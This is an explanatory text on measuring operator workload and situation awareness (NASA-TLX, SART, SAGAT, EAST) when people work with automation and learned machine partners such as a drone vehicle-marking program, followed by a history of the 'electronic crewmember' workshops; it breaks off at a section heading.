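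De Winter placed workload near one end of a continuum, where the measuring procedure also defines the quantity and the number is useful only if it predicts something. Length is near the other end, because it exists whether or not anyone measures it. If nearly everyone uses one questionnaire, workload in effect becomes whatever that questionnaire measures. De Winter considered the questionnaire the product of serious research and did not reject it or the concept of workload. Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues had already defended the concept in 2008 on similar grounds, arguing that workload is measurable and useful for prediction.

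De Waard and Lewis-Evans accepted most of this in their reply but objected to using any questionnaire on its own to measure workload. They wanted researchers to record performance and, if possible, bodily signals alongside ratings. These measures can disagree, and they thought the disagreements were informative. For example, a high rating with steady performance suggests that the operator is struggling to keep up. Matthews and colleagues went further and suggested that ratings describe people's perceptions of themselves and are only loosely related to brain activity.

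De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, renewed the criticism, and *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025) replied that they had ignored extensive research on how different workload measures behave. Babaei and colleagues tested NASA-TLX and a newer questionnaire on a typical computer task and found little evidence that the two agreed or responded to changes that matter to designers.

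The evidence suggests that the scale can usually show that the same people found one condition harder than another, at least when the conditions differ a good deal, but it can't supply an absolute limit. Babaei and colleagues cite one review of 556 papers in which scores averaged 42, and another in which they ranged from about 6 to nearly 89, depending on the task, the operators and the stress they were under. A contract for the drone station that required a score under 50 would mean very little. A requirement that the same crews score no higher on the new station than on the old one would be easier to defend. The UK Ministry of Defence has not imposed a scale of its own. The fourth part of its *Human Factors for Designers of Systems* (2008), since superseded, had a section that offered workload techniques only as possible methods, with their advantages and disadvantages.

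### Monitoring in place of doing

All these scales were developed for people who were actively doing a task. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why automation often leaves people with a different and harder job. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft.

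Watching is hard because people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes, however motivated they are. An alarm can detect problems instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If managers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator also can't properly check those decisions, especially at the speed the computer makes them, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

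Taking over is no easier, because skills fade without practice and an operator who has only been watching lacks a detailed picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than usual. Bainbridge also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance fell when a computer assisted, because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

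Only part of this applies to the vehicle-marking program. An operator can check a box by looking at what is inside it, which is much easier than checking a computer's control of a chemical reaction. But a vehicle the program has missed has no box, so the operator can find it only by searching the whole picture, which is the job the program was supposed to take over.

A job that is harder in Bainbridge's sense need not produce a high workload score. Babaei and colleagues mention two groups who did nothing but wait and whose NASA-TLX scores averaged 12.0 and 14.8. An operator watching a quiet screen may give a similarly low score and still miss an important event.

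### Checking, not checking and relearning

Suppose the drone operator who scored 60 now gets the vehicle-marking program, and it finds most of the vehicles. The operator glances at each box and scans the rest of the picture from time to time. Mental demand falls from 70 to 45, temporal demand from 60 to 40, effort from 65 to 40, performance from 40 to 30 (an improvement) and frustration from 35 to 20. With the same weights, the overall score is 39.

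A second operator on the same station has stopped checking and passes every box on. This operator also has less to think about, has more time and needs less effort, and believes the work is going well because nobody has pointed out any mistakes. The two operators' ratings could be identical, and the score would again be 39. Hart and Staveland recognised that people can reduce the workload they experience by shedding tasks or lowering their standards. A secondary task would not distinguish the two operators, since both have spare capacity, and their heart rates might be similar.

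Measuring performance alongside workload may still not show whether the operator is contributing. De Winter reproduces a grid, adapted from the psychologist Peter Hancock, for interpreting the two measures together. In this grid, lower workload with steady performance means that the operator's skill has developed. This is reasonable when a person works alone, as in the manual tracking tasks that Hancock studied, but with a capable partner the same pattern can mean that the operator has stopped contributing. If 5 per cent of the program's boxes are wrong, a trial with 20 boxes has about a 36 per cent chance of containing no wrong box, and then an operator who checks the boxes will do no better than one who doesn't. To tell these operators apart, testers would have to plant wrong boxes and unmarked vehicles in the video and count how many each operator catches. They could also use eye tracking,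 which Damacharla and colleagues list as a way to measure where operators direct their attention.

A partner that keeps changing can raise the score instead. After the winter retraining, an operator has to relearn what a box near a farm track is likely to mean, and the score might rise from 39 to 55. NASA-TLX could detect the rise, and higher ratings for mental demand and frustration would hint at the reason, but snow on the ground or a worse program could produce the same ratings. To find the cause, testers could have the same operators work through the same video with the old and new versions, and repeat the ratings over several days. If the score falls back towards 39, relearning probably caused the rise. If it stays at 55, the new version is probably harder to work with. With an update every month, some operators might never finish relearning, and a trial with well-practised crews would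 miss that extra workload.

A rise in reported workload is not always a problem, because an operator who has become suspicious of the new version and started checking again will also report more work. A project team that simply chose the version with the lowest workload score could end up with the one that operators check least.

### Recent experiments with drones and robots

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 show that assistance can lower reported workload, or improve results without necessarily lowering it. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people controlled a robot swarm both by direct remote control and through a helper robot that herded the others. The average raw TLX score, on a 21-point scale, was 11.87 with direct control and 9.66 with the helper, a drop of about 19 per cent and a large effect by the usual statistical standards. How tightly the swarm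 kept together made no significant difference. Each person tried both methods under the same time limits, so the comparison does not depend on different people using the scale in the same way. The helper took over the detailed steering, but participants still had to watch the swarm's shape and decide when to switch commands. The result is therefore weak evidence about workload with a partner whose judgements people would need to check.

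*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) is closer to that situation. Its software agent suggested next steps to operators, each controlling several drones. The operators found 20 per cent more targets with the advice, and most strongly preferred having it. The researchers had predicted little change in mental demand, because the agent guided the operator but also created additional tasks. The evidence for the extra targets is fairly thin. The p-value was 0.04 on a test that looked only for an improvement, and would be about 0.08 on one that also allowed for the agent making things worse. Everyone also flew the four scenarios in the same order, which can make it harder to separate the effect of advice from that of practice.

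*A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) pairs operators with a learned model that interprets images and text. Participants monitored a simulated drone on a disaster mission, either with standard displays alone or with the model's interpretation of the mission and suggested actions. The researchers compared the conditions on three of the six NASA-TLX subscales (mental demand, effort and frustration) and asked about trust separately. Lower ratings on those three would be good for a tired operator, but they would be just as likely if the operator had accepted the model's account of the scene without looking at the video.

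## Situation awareness

Situation awareness is an operator's knowledge of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Testers have to measure it as well as workload, because an operator with a low workload may have very little idea of what is on the ground. The term probably began as aircrew slang. Robert Taylor, who developed the SART rating scale, thought that American F-15 crews might have coined it "because they need it and sometimes lack it".

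In October 1989 NATO held a symposium in Copenhagen devoted to situation awareness. AGARD, NATO's advisory group for aerospace research, published the proceedings in 1990 as *Situational Awareness in Aerospace Operations*. They contain early accounts of the two methods that researchers have since tested most. Mica Endsley, then at the American aircraft maker Northrop, stopped a flight simulation without warning and questioned the pilots about it. Taylor had pilots rate the situation themselves. Both treated awareness as something in the pilot's head. In 2006 researchers at the Human Factors Integration Defence Technology Centre argued that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and machines, and used a third method to study it.

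### One head or a whole system

Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the things that matter, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. At the first level, a drone operator notices a truck beside a farm. At the second, the operator realises that it is a supply truck and that the farm was supposed to be empty. At the third, the operator expects the truck to reach the bridge before the patrol does. The levels are useful to a tester because an operator can manage one and fail at the next. Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, count Endsley's 1995 paper on the model among the most cited in ergonomics. They also call situation awareness one of the discipline's most controversial topics and say that it still has no universally accepted definition.

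The rival concept is distributed situation awareness. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, define it as the knowledge that is active in a system for a particular task, whether people or devices hold it. In their example, a firefighter's handheld gas analyser shows that the fumes at a fire have passed a threshold. The firefighter reads the display, decides that the building is dangerous and pauses in the doorway. The incident commander sees the pause and orders the crew out. The crew gets out in time, although none of the three has all the information and the commander never learns the gas reading.

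On this view, team members' knowledge needs to be compatible but seldom identical. Stanton and colleagues warn that making people share their mental pictures can do harm, because talking takes time and may draw attention to things that don't matter for the task. They say the analyser has awareness, but only in the sense that it holds relevant information.

The choice between the two concepts affects what an investigator looks for. Stanton and colleagues apply the distributed version to the loss of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected because the aircraft's systems no longer had valid airspeeds, and the crew did not know why it had disconnected or which control inputs would help. An investigator who considers only the pilots' awareness starts with what the crew did not know, while one who follows the information through the system starts with the missing airspeeds and asks why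 the reason for the disconnection never reached the crew.

The same approach would help with the vehicle-marking program because it separates two faults that need different repairs. If the program boxed a truck and the operator overlooked the box, the information was in the system but did not reach the operator. If the program and the operator both missed the truck, the system never had the information. The distributed concept is less helpful when a person has to take over from the machine. An operator whose program has just crashed needs to know where the trucks are, and can no longer get that information from the program. The word "awareness" also fits badly when the machine is wrong. If the program mistakes a tractor for a truck and boxes it, the information it holds is false.

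### SART

To build a scale in aircrew's own terms, Taylor interviewed 84 RAF aircrew in three phases. In the first, test aircrew described flights on which awareness was high or low, and Taylor reduced their 43 descriptions to 29. On one of the low-awareness flights, the pilot completed a roll to the left, saw no sign of it because the head-up display had frozen, and tried to roll again.

In the second phase, Taylor's interviewers showed 15 test aircrew three of these flights at a time. Each named something important for awareness that two of the flights shared and the third lacked, such as a familiar situation or good information, and then rated all 29 flights on it. This produced 44 rating dimensions. Taylor used a statistical technique to group dimensions whose ratings rose and fell together, and picked ten to represent the rest. After another ten aircrew had rated flights on these ten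 dimensions, he sorted the dimensions into three groups.

| Group | What the pilot rates, from 1 (low) to 7 (high) |
|---|---|
| Demand on attention | How unstable, how complex and how variable the situation is |
| Supply of attention | Alertness, concentration, division of attention, spare mental capacity |
| Understanding | Quantity of information, quality of information, familiarity |

In the last phase, 24 Tornado pilots and 19 navigators stationed in Germany rated a set of tactical decisions on all ten scales, on the three groups of scales (demand, supply and understanding) and on situation awareness itself. The resulting Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART) has a long form with the ten scales and a short form in which pilots rate only the three groups.

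Neither form originally came with a formula for a total. Taylor and his colleague Steve Selcon told the Copenhagen meeting that someone would need to do more research to get a single number. *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*, a later guide to the method, gives the usual formula:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose a drone operator working without the vehicle-marking program rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 5. The score is 5 − (6 − 5) = 4. The RAF then installs the program, which takes over much of the searching. The situation now demands less attention and the operator supplies less, so both ratings fall to 3. Understanding stays at 5, and the score is 5 − (3 − 3) = 5. Awareness has apparently improved, even if the operator does not know which vehicles the program tends to miss.

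Taylor intended part of this rise. He listed ways a computer crew member could improve a pilot's awareness, and the first was to reduce demand by automating unwanted work. A pilot who uses the freed attention to look around may know more, but the formula does not account for how the pilot uses it. If the drone operator's understanding had fallen from 5 to 4 when the program arrived, the score would have stayed at 4. An operator on a dull night shift who rates understanding at 2, demand at 1 and supply at 4 scores 5 despite barely understanding the situation.

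Taylor's own data give little support for the subtraction. Among the Tornado pilots, the plain rating of situation awareness correlated at 0.42 with understanding, but only at 0.04 with demand and 0.08 with supply, the other two quantities in the formula. The navigators' awareness ratings were related to all three, so the pilots' result may not be general. Taylor concluded that only understanding was consistently related to awareness. A tester who uses SART should therefore report the three ratings separately and look at understanding first.

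Operators sometimes rate their understanding lower when they don't understand a machine, as in one of Selcon and Taylor's experiments. Eighteen student pilots saw two aircraft attitudes one after the other and had to make the first control movement from the second towards the first. When the second attitude appeared in the symbols of a head-up display, which they had never used, they rated their understanding lower and the demand higher than with a familiar instrument, and they took longer to respond. SART detected a real difficulty, but the students could see that the symbols were new to them. An operator of the vehicle program has no such warning after the winter retraining, because the program's boxes look the same as they did in summer.

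The main objection to asking people to rate their own situation awareness is that the ratings may not reflect how aware they were. In *Situation Awareness Measurement*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues reviewed 17 methods for the Human Factors Integration Defence Technology Centre and listed several problems with self-ratings. People who did well in a trial tend to conclude that their awareness was good, and they forget the periods when it was poor. They may also be unable to rate poor awareness at all, because they don't know what they missed, such as a truck they overlooked.

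A tester could add a scale for how well the operator can predict the machine. The 44 original dimensions included "predictability", but it referred to the situation as a whole and did not make the final ten. Taylor thought more scales for understanding could be particularly useful, but warned that arbitrary additions would raise doubts about validity. An extra scale would also have the same weakness as the others, since operators can be confidently wrong about a program. However, it would be easy to add, and a drop in the rating after an update would show the project team that crews had noticed a difference.

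### SAGAT

Endsley's method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), measures situation awareness without relying on people to know what they missed. The pilot flies a simulated mission. At a random moment the simulation stops, the displays and the view outside go blank, and the pilot answers questions about the situation at that instant. The version for air combat had 36 questions, covering all three of Endsley's levels. Each pilot gets a random selection at each stop, so that pilots cannot prepare for particular questions or work out what the tester is interested in. The tester compares the answers with the simulator's records. For a few questions, such as which enemy aircraft is the most urgent threat, a panel of experts supplies the correct answer.

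Endsley tested two of the ways this procedure could fail. The first was that pilots would forget what they knew before they could report it. In 15 simulated fights of two aircraft against four, experienced fighter pilots answered every question in random order after the stop. Their answers were no less accurate after five or six minutes, though Endsley pointed out that they had nothing else to do in that time. The second was that the stops would change how the pilots flew afterwards. Five teams flew with up to three stops of up to two minutes each, and their results did not differ significantly from those of flights without stops. With so few teams, a modest effect could have gone undetected. Endsley was cautious about the finding and advised testers to include some trials without stops.

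Salmon and colleagues found more evidence of validity for SAGAT than for almost any other method. In one study, four fighter pilots got nearly the same average scores in two sets of trials, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. In another, pilots who could report an enemy aircraft when the simulation was frozen were three times as likely to shoot it down later. This is better support than SART has, because shooting down an aircraft is an observable result rather than another opinion from the same pilot. SAGAT's disadvantages are practical, as it needs a simulator and interrupts the work, and nobody can freeze a real operation with people in several places. For infantry exercises, researchers have tried the "Angel of Death" technique, in which an umpire declares a randomly chosen soldier dead and then questions him.

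Another objection is that experts may not need the details that SAGAT tests. Stanton and colleagues cite evidence that a better mental picture is often a simpler one. An experienced pilot might remember that an aircraft is no threat and forget its height. Endsley's pilots did remember such details for several minutes, so the objection has limited force in air combat. It may be stronger for an operator who deliberately leaves the details to a machine. Martin Fracker, a US Air Force researcher, reported to the Copenhagen meeting that people paid most attention to what threatened them. In a simple computer game, they recalled the positions of enemy aircraft better when the aircraft were attacking them than when they were fighting someone else. Operators may therefore know little about what a program is doing if it has worked well for months and does not look like a threat.

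### Questions about a learned partner

Most SAGAT questions are about the outside world, so they work as well with a machine-learning partner as without one. If the simulation contains four trucks, the correct answer is four, however many the program has marked. If the tester includes some of the program's mistakes in the scenario, an operator who has stopped checking its boxes will get the questions about them wrong. SAGAT can therefore distinguish the operator who checks from the one who doesn't, even though their workload scores are identical.

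Questions about the program itself are harder to mark. Endsley could look up the right answers because the simulator's computer had them, and with fixed automation a tester can also look up how the machine will respond. The vehicle program has no specification of how it will respond, but a tester can still mark a particular answer without one.

| Question to the operator during a stop | Where the correct answer comes from |
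|---|---|
| How many vehicles are in the picture? | The simulation |
| Which vehicles has the program missed? | The simulation, compared with the program's boxes |
| Would the program box this tractor if it were under snow? | A run of the program on that picture |
| Why did the program box this shed? | Often no agreed answer |

The third question tests projection, Endsley's highest level, and the tester can mark it even though the program's inner workings are obscure. If the partner keeps learning, the tester would have to save a copy of it at the stop. A planning assistant built on a language model needs more care, because its answer depends on the earlier exchange and may also vary by chance. The tester could save the whole exchange and run the assistant from that point 100 times. If it recommends the northern route in 70 of the runs, an officer who estimated the chance at 70 per cent has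 understood it well, unlike one who was certain it would recommend the southern route.

The method does not work for explanations of the program's behaviour. An engineer may say that a shed resembles a truck in its outline and heat, but this is a hypothesis about the program, and another engineer may have a different one. A score that marked operators wrong for disagreeing with an engineer would measure only their agreement with that engineer.

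Choosing the questions is also harder than marking the answers. Salmon and colleagues describe the usual preparation, in which analysts interview experts and break down the task to find out what an operator needs to know. Experienced pilots can provide this information for a fighter, but a newly retrained program may not have any experts yet, and a team writing questions in July may not think to include snow. The team could run the old and new versions on the same stored video and test crews on the frames where the two versions' boxes differ. The questions would then focus on the behaviour that had changed, but only in conditions that the stored video covers.

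Several researchers have proposed measuring people's awareness of an AI system separately from their awareness of the world. In 2020 Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology adapted Endsley's three levels to do this. They proposed that a user should know what the AI has done, why it did so, and what it will do next or would do in other circumstances. Testers can check this with SAGAT-style questions. The distributed approach includes a similar idea, which Stanton and colleagues call "meta-SA". It means knowing what the other members of the system know, and therefore where to go for a piece of information. For the drone operator, this would include knowing that the program is a poor source of information about vehicles under trees.

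QUASA, a method that Salmon and colleagues include in their review, would usefully add confidence ratings to such tests. Command staff judge whether statements about the situation are true or false and rate how confident they are in each answer. Suppose operators predict whether the program will box each of 20 objects, and it boxes half of them. They get 17 right with the summer version but only 11 with the winter version, about what they would get by guessing. If their confidence has fallen too, they know that the program has changed and will probably be careful. If they are as confident as before, they don't know it has changed, which is more dangerous. Neither a workload score nor the SART total would reveal this overconfidence.

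### EAST

Walker and colleagues used EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork), a combination of seven methods, in the Army command post at Warminster. EAST describes a whole team and its equipment, and it produces three kinds of network. The task network shows the team's goals and the order in which it pursues them. The social network shows who communicates with whom. The information network shows what the team as a whole has to know and how those pieces of information are connected.

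*Distributed situation awareness in an Airborne Warning and Control System* (Stewart, Stanton and colleagues, 2008) applied this approach to the RAF's E-3D Sentry, a radar aircraft whose crew built up a picture of the air battle and passed it to fighter pilots and staff on the ground. The researchers followed a crew through a series of simulated air battles. They first broke the mission into tasks, such as taking up station, managing the battle and defending the aircraft. They also recorded communications between crew members and analysed what the crew did at critical decision points.

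An analyst builds the information network from accounts of decisions by extracting the things they refer to, such as "threat", "weapons" and "intent". The analyst then links these with simple relations, such as "aircraft has weapons", and marks which items are in use in each phase of the mission and who is using them. In the E-3D study, the marked items moved from one part of the crew to another as the battle progressed. No single part of the crew ever had full awareness of the battle, and a tester who questioned only one crew member would have got different results in different phases.

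Stanton and colleagues describe a similar study, of a Type 23 frigate's operations room, in more detail. An observer at the Navy's training simulators at HMS Dryad plugged into a crew member's console and listened to the radio exchanges. The resulting network had 64 items of information, 12 of which had at least five links to others. The crew used ten of these 12 when engaging targets but only five when identifying them. "Intelligence" was important only in the planning phase. A designer could use such a network to decide what to put on whose screen. But it does not show whether any of the information was correct, because the items are topics, such as "range" or "threat", and the network would look the same if an officer had the wrong range.

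This gap is serious for a learned partner. On an information network for the drone station, the vehicle program would be linked to "vehicle", "position" and the operator. The links would be the same after the winter retraining, because the program would still pass the same kinds of information to the same person, so an analyst comparing the two networks would see no change.

EAST can detect a change in how people use the program. If operators used to ask a colleague to confirm each box and have stopped, a link in the social network weakens or disappears. The information network also changes if the planning assistant begins to supply estimates that used to come from an intelligence officer. Finding these changes means repeating the study, which is slow even with the software the developers wrote to speed it up. Walker and colleagues contrast EAST with cognitive work analysis, which maps everything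 that a system's constraints would allow to happen. An analyst worried about what a machine partner might do after its next update would also need a method like this, though the constraints on a learned model are hard to write down.

In *Using EAST to Inform Systems Architecture Design*, Steane, Hart and colleagues (2023) used EAST to consider drones and automatic image recognition for mountain rescue before the AI tool had been built into the work. The British team, from the defence company Thales and the University of Bristol, gave five members of mountain rescue teams an imaginary case of a missing person in a national park. The rescuers described how they would search now and how they might search with more advanced drones. An independent expert checked the resulting networks.

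The drone added many tasks for the person in charge of the search, who would have to check batteries and daylight, plan a flight path, and typically wait 20 to 30 minutes for permission from the Civil Aviation Authority. It also produced much more information, which made image recognition look attractive. Steane and colleagues saw a risk that teams would mistake the recognition software for an autonomous crew member and let it replace the person who watches the drone's pictures. They thought a human on the ground would still have to confirm what the software found. They also recommended training and on-screen confidence estimates to make the software's abilities clear, but warned that this openness could lead people to trust it too much.

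These warnings are sensible, and a design team needed only five interviews to get them. But they are predictions, because nobody in the study had worked with the software. The networks could not show how rescuers would respond to a program that was right nine times out of ten, or to one that began to behave differently in its second winter. The obvious next step is to redraw the networks from real searches.

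Yusuf and Baber (2022), in *Formalizing Distributed Situation Awareness in Multi-Agent Networks*, set out a formal version of the distributed approach for networks of agents. They note that work on the approach has typically studied human teams and described their information in qualitative maps. If a formal network recorded how accurate each source was, and not only that it existed, it would finally show a difference between the retrained vehicle program and the old one.

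### Is situation awareness folk psychology?

In 2004 the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that situation awareness and similar concepts, such as complacency, were folk psychology, meaning everyday ideas about the mind that had acquired a scientific name. They said that these concepts replace one label with another and present the new label as an explanation, that nobody can prove them wrong, and that people apply them far beyond the situations in which they have been studied.

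Accident reports provide the clearest example of the first complaint. An aircraft flies into a hillside, and the investigators conclude that the crew had lost situation awareness, citing the crash itself as evidence. The phrase adds nothing to the fact that the crew did not know where the ground was, and it can discourage anyone from asking why they did not know.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, in the paper in which they also defended mental workload. They argued that many experiments support the concept of situation awareness, that it is distinct from performance, and that it helps designers because poor awareness and high workload call for different remedies. They also pointed out that a tester can compare a person's awareness with the true state of the world, which is an advantage over workload.

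The distinction between situation awareness and performance matters most with automation. Adams, Tenney and Pew, whose work Stanton and colleagues summarise, observed in 1995 that a pilot in an automated aircraft can perform well with very little awareness. Awareness is therefore not just another name for good performance. Researchers could also use a SAGAT test during the quiet part of such a flight to make a falsifiable prediction, that pilots who answer badly will be slower to cope when the automation fails.

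The reply succeeds for SAGAT, because a pilot's answers can be wrong and have predicted later results. It is less convincing for the SART total, which can rise while understanding falls. Distributed awareness is the most open to the charge that nobody can prove it wrong. Stanton and colleagues assume that a team performs best when its distributed awareness is good, but an analyst who draws the network after the event and judges it by the outcome has not tested that assumption. Their frigate study was descriptive, and they said the theory still needed evidence.

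Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about accident reports also stands, and it is more pressing for machine partners built with machine learning. Suppose the vehicle program misses a truck under snow and a patrol drives into an ambush. An inquiry could easily conclude that the operator had lost awareness of the program's limits. But if the project team had never tested the program under snow, nobody knew those limits, so the operator could not have lost awareness of them.

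## The computer as a crew member

While developing SART, Robert Taylor also worked on the idea that a computer could be a member of an aircraft's crew. Air forces had reason to be interested, because future combat aircraft were likely to have a single seat, and something would have to take over the work that the navigator did in the RAF's two-seat Tornado. Researchers called such a computer an "electronic crewmember" or, less formally, a "black box back seater".

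The idea came partly from *Star Wars*. According to the introduction to Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), the proceedings of a 1990 workshop, people had speculated about teams of pilots and robots ever since Luke Skywalker and R2-D2 destroyed the Death Star. A real robot would have been too heavy for a fighter, so engineers set out to supply only its intelligence. In 1985 the United States began a programme to do this, called the Pilot's Associate.

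Two years later, US Air Force researchers presented a paper in London and Swansea that dealt partly with sharing work between a pilot and an electronic crewmember. Both audiences asked whether the pilot was always in charge, whether a pilot and a computer were really a team, and why there should be a pilot at all.

### The workshops of 1988, 1990 and 1994

American, British and German air force researchers met to discuss these questions at Ingolstadt in Germany in September 1988. They met there again in 1990, and in Cambridge in 1994. The organisers, who included Taylor each time, subtitled the first workshop "Can They Work Together?", the second "Is the Team Maturing?" and the third "Can We Trust the Team?"

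At the 1990 workshop, engineers described expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Each did a narrow job, such as suggesting tactics for air combat, choosing what to display or planning an attack on a ground target. Participants then split into six groups that mixed pilots, cockpit designers and AI specialists. A British Tornado pilot who had arrived sceptical said at the end that an electronic crewmember could save his life by guiding him home when he was short of fuel.

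The organisers also concluded that the pilot, rather than the machine, would have to adapt for the near future, because no existing AI system truly learned. The researchers who developed the idea of human-machine teamwork were therefore thinking mainly of machines whose behaviour engineers had specified.

The end of the Cold War and the government reorganisations that followed delayed the third workshop until September 1994. Taylor and Reising (1995) edited its proceedings, *The Human-Electronic Crew*; John Reising was an engineering psychologist at the US Air Force's Wright Laboratory. The organisers used "trust" to cover both the pilot's attitude to the computer and how far commanders should trust the decisions that the pilot and computer reached together. They asked, among other things, whether there were decisions that such a team should never make, and what checks should be placed on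 it.

Group Captain Miller, who sponsored human factors research at the Ministry of Defence, gave the opening address. He complained that manufacturers designed avionics before considering how the parts would fit together in the cockpit, and that aircrew normally had to put up with the result. It had taken almost ten years for the Jaguar strike aircraft to get a satisfactory upgrade to its navigation and attack system. Britain had since made some progress by considering human factors earlier in procurement. But Miller thought integration only ensured that the parts worked together, and that future systems would also have to share the crew's intellectual work.

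### No surprises, and the human in charge

The aircrew at Cambridge did not object to an electronic crewmember as long as it never surprised them and they were always in charge. They also wanted designers to involve them as early as possible. They did not want to become "tag along button pushers", and preferred an aid that supplied information relevant to their own decision criteria. The organisers suspected that this would not be enough, because missions were becoming more complex and crews smaller.

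Pilot interviews that Hicks and Ross reported in 1990 give some of the reasons for these demands. The pilots welcomed automation for routine monitoring and very busy periods, but disliked the idea that the division of work might change in flight. They wanted to know how every system would perform throughout a mission, and a computer that did a task only some of the time would give them one more thing to remember. Their "nightmare" was an aircraft that presented a clear but false tactical picture because an enemy had deceived its sensors.

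The pilots wanted a clear display of who was in control of what, and most wanted to see at least part of how the computer had reached its decisions, but they recognised that reading these explanations, or approving each action, might add to their workload. Hicks and Ross warned that the sample was small, that those interviewed might be more cautious than pilots just joining squadrons, and that pilots' opinions could be wrong. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what would make pilots reject a system than of what would make one effective.

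Taylor and his colleague Steve Selcon tried to give the machine a larger role while leaving the pilot in charge. In a paper in AGARD's *Combat Automation for Airborne Weapon Systems* (1993), they described three ways of dividing the work. Under manual control, the pilot flies and the machine carries out commands. Under supervisory control, the pilot delegates tasks to the machine and watches it perform them, which raises the monitoring problems Bainbridge had described. Taylor and Selcon preferred what they called co-operative functioning, in which only the human sets the mission's goals, but the computer has enough knowledge of them to help solve problems such as choosing a route.

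The idea already had critics. Irving Statler of NASA wrote the official evaluation of the symposium where Taylor and Selcon presented their paper. He rejected the word "intelligence" for machines and saw no use in relating machine intelligence to human intelligence. Yet he also compared information sharing between a person and a machine to communication within a human team.

### Goals, resources, structure and processes

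Selcon and Taylor had presented their model of teamwork at the 1990 workshop. They based it on social psychology, particularly Joseph McGrath's work on how small groups function. The model has four parts. A team has goals, and it needs resources, such as skills and equipment, to reach them. Its structure determines who does what and who can use which resources. Its processes are the ways its members communicate and interact.

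Two kinds of feedback then change the team. A team that falls short of its goals may need different resources, as when a human team recruits an expert. As its members learn and adapt, its structure may change, so that a different member takes the lead or tasks move between members.

Selcon and Taylor turned the model into an audit of 20 items, five for each part. They meant it for judging proposed designs as well as finished systems.

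| Part of the model | What the person doing the audit judges |
|---|---|
| Goals | Whether goals are clear, shared, important to the mission and achievable, and whether members notice when they change |
| Resources | Whether there is enough expertise, ready for use, varied, compatible and possible to extend |
| Structure | Whether performance goals govern the organisation, members can reach the resources they need, they conform to the team's norms, and tasks can move between them; and how independently each member works |
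| Processes | Whether there are several channels of communication, information flows both ways, members take turns to lead, they share an understanding of the situation, and they accept each other's judgements |

Selcon and Taylor worked through what each part would mean for a pilot and a computer. For resources, they noted that people are bad at combining many uncertain pieces of evidence statistically but good at making a judgement from a summary. The computer could therefore combine the evidence and summarise it for the pilot, who would make the judgement. On structure, they pointed out that a computer managing the displays takes over part of the leadership, because it controls what the pilot knows. This can happen even if the pilot formally has the final say on every decision.

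Selcon and Taylor also foresaw that an interface that learns from a pilot's behaviour can pick up the pilot's bad habits. If a pilot always ignores a certain sensor, for example, the interface might stop showing it. They proposed that the system should adapt to the goals of the task, and that pilot and computer should both get enough feedback on their results to correct themselves. This is a sound principle, but it depends on being able to measure progress towards the goal during the mission. One of those goals was maintaining the pilot's situation awareness, which is hard to measure even in a simulator.

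Selcon and Taylor acknowledged that a model derived from human teams would miss any characteristics found only in teams of people and computers. They also acknowledged that the model assumed a high degree of trust, although a pilot who lost trust in the computer might refuse to use it. Some of the items fit a machine better than others. It is easy to establish whether information flows both ways between a pilot and a computer, but hard to say what it would mean for a computer to conform to a team's norms. A low rating on that item may mean that the team is poor or that the question does not apply.

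### Evidence from Tornado crews

The model came from textbooks, but much of the evidence for it came from RAF crews. Taylor and Selcon used the audit to compare teamwork in the two-seat Tornado with teamwork in the single-seat Harrier, where the pilot's only partner was the aircraft's avionics. Lucas, Selcon and colleagues summarised the results in Taylor and Reising's proceedings. Fifteen of the 20 items were sensitive to differences between the mission scenarios, but only four, all of them processes, differed significantly between the two types of crew: two-way communication, shared initiative, common knowledge and trust.

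At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance would produce about one significant difference among 20 items, so four in the same part of the model are unlikely to be an accident. The cause is less certain, because the Harrier differed from the Tornado in more ways than lacking a navigator. The Harrier also had ordinary avionics rather than an electronic crewmember, so the comparison shows what pilots lacked with that equipment.

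Lucas, Selcon and colleagues next studied how a pilot and navigator communicate, so that designers could build a computer that communicated in the same way. They analysed video of five pilots and five navigators who had flown ground-attack missions in a Tornado simulator without knowing that anyone would study their conversation. Threats appeared on the way to the targets, and each mission ended with an emergency. The researchers sorted everything the crews said into five types: unprompted statements of fact, announcements that someone was taking or should take an action, questions, answers and discussions.

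Statements of fact outnumbered all other types of remark combined. Navigators spoke about twice as often as pilots, though with only ten people the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.0505). Lucas and colleagues concluded that an electronic crewmember would have to volunteer information regularly. A computer that only answered questions would provide very little of what a navigator provides. To volunteer information usefully, the computer would have to infer what the pilot was trying to do, as a navigator does from training and experience.

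The researchers saw a weakness in this conclusion. If the Tornado displayed some information only to the navigator, the navigator had to say it aloud, so part of the pattern came from the cockpit's layout. They also inferred high trust because crews did not contradict each other and had few discussions. Trust is a possible explanation, but crews may also have had little to disagree about, or too little time to disagree. A pilot's silence would be even harder to interpret with a computer, since it could mean that the pilot trusted the computer, had not heard it or had stopped listening.

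### The 1994 experiment on unco-operative help

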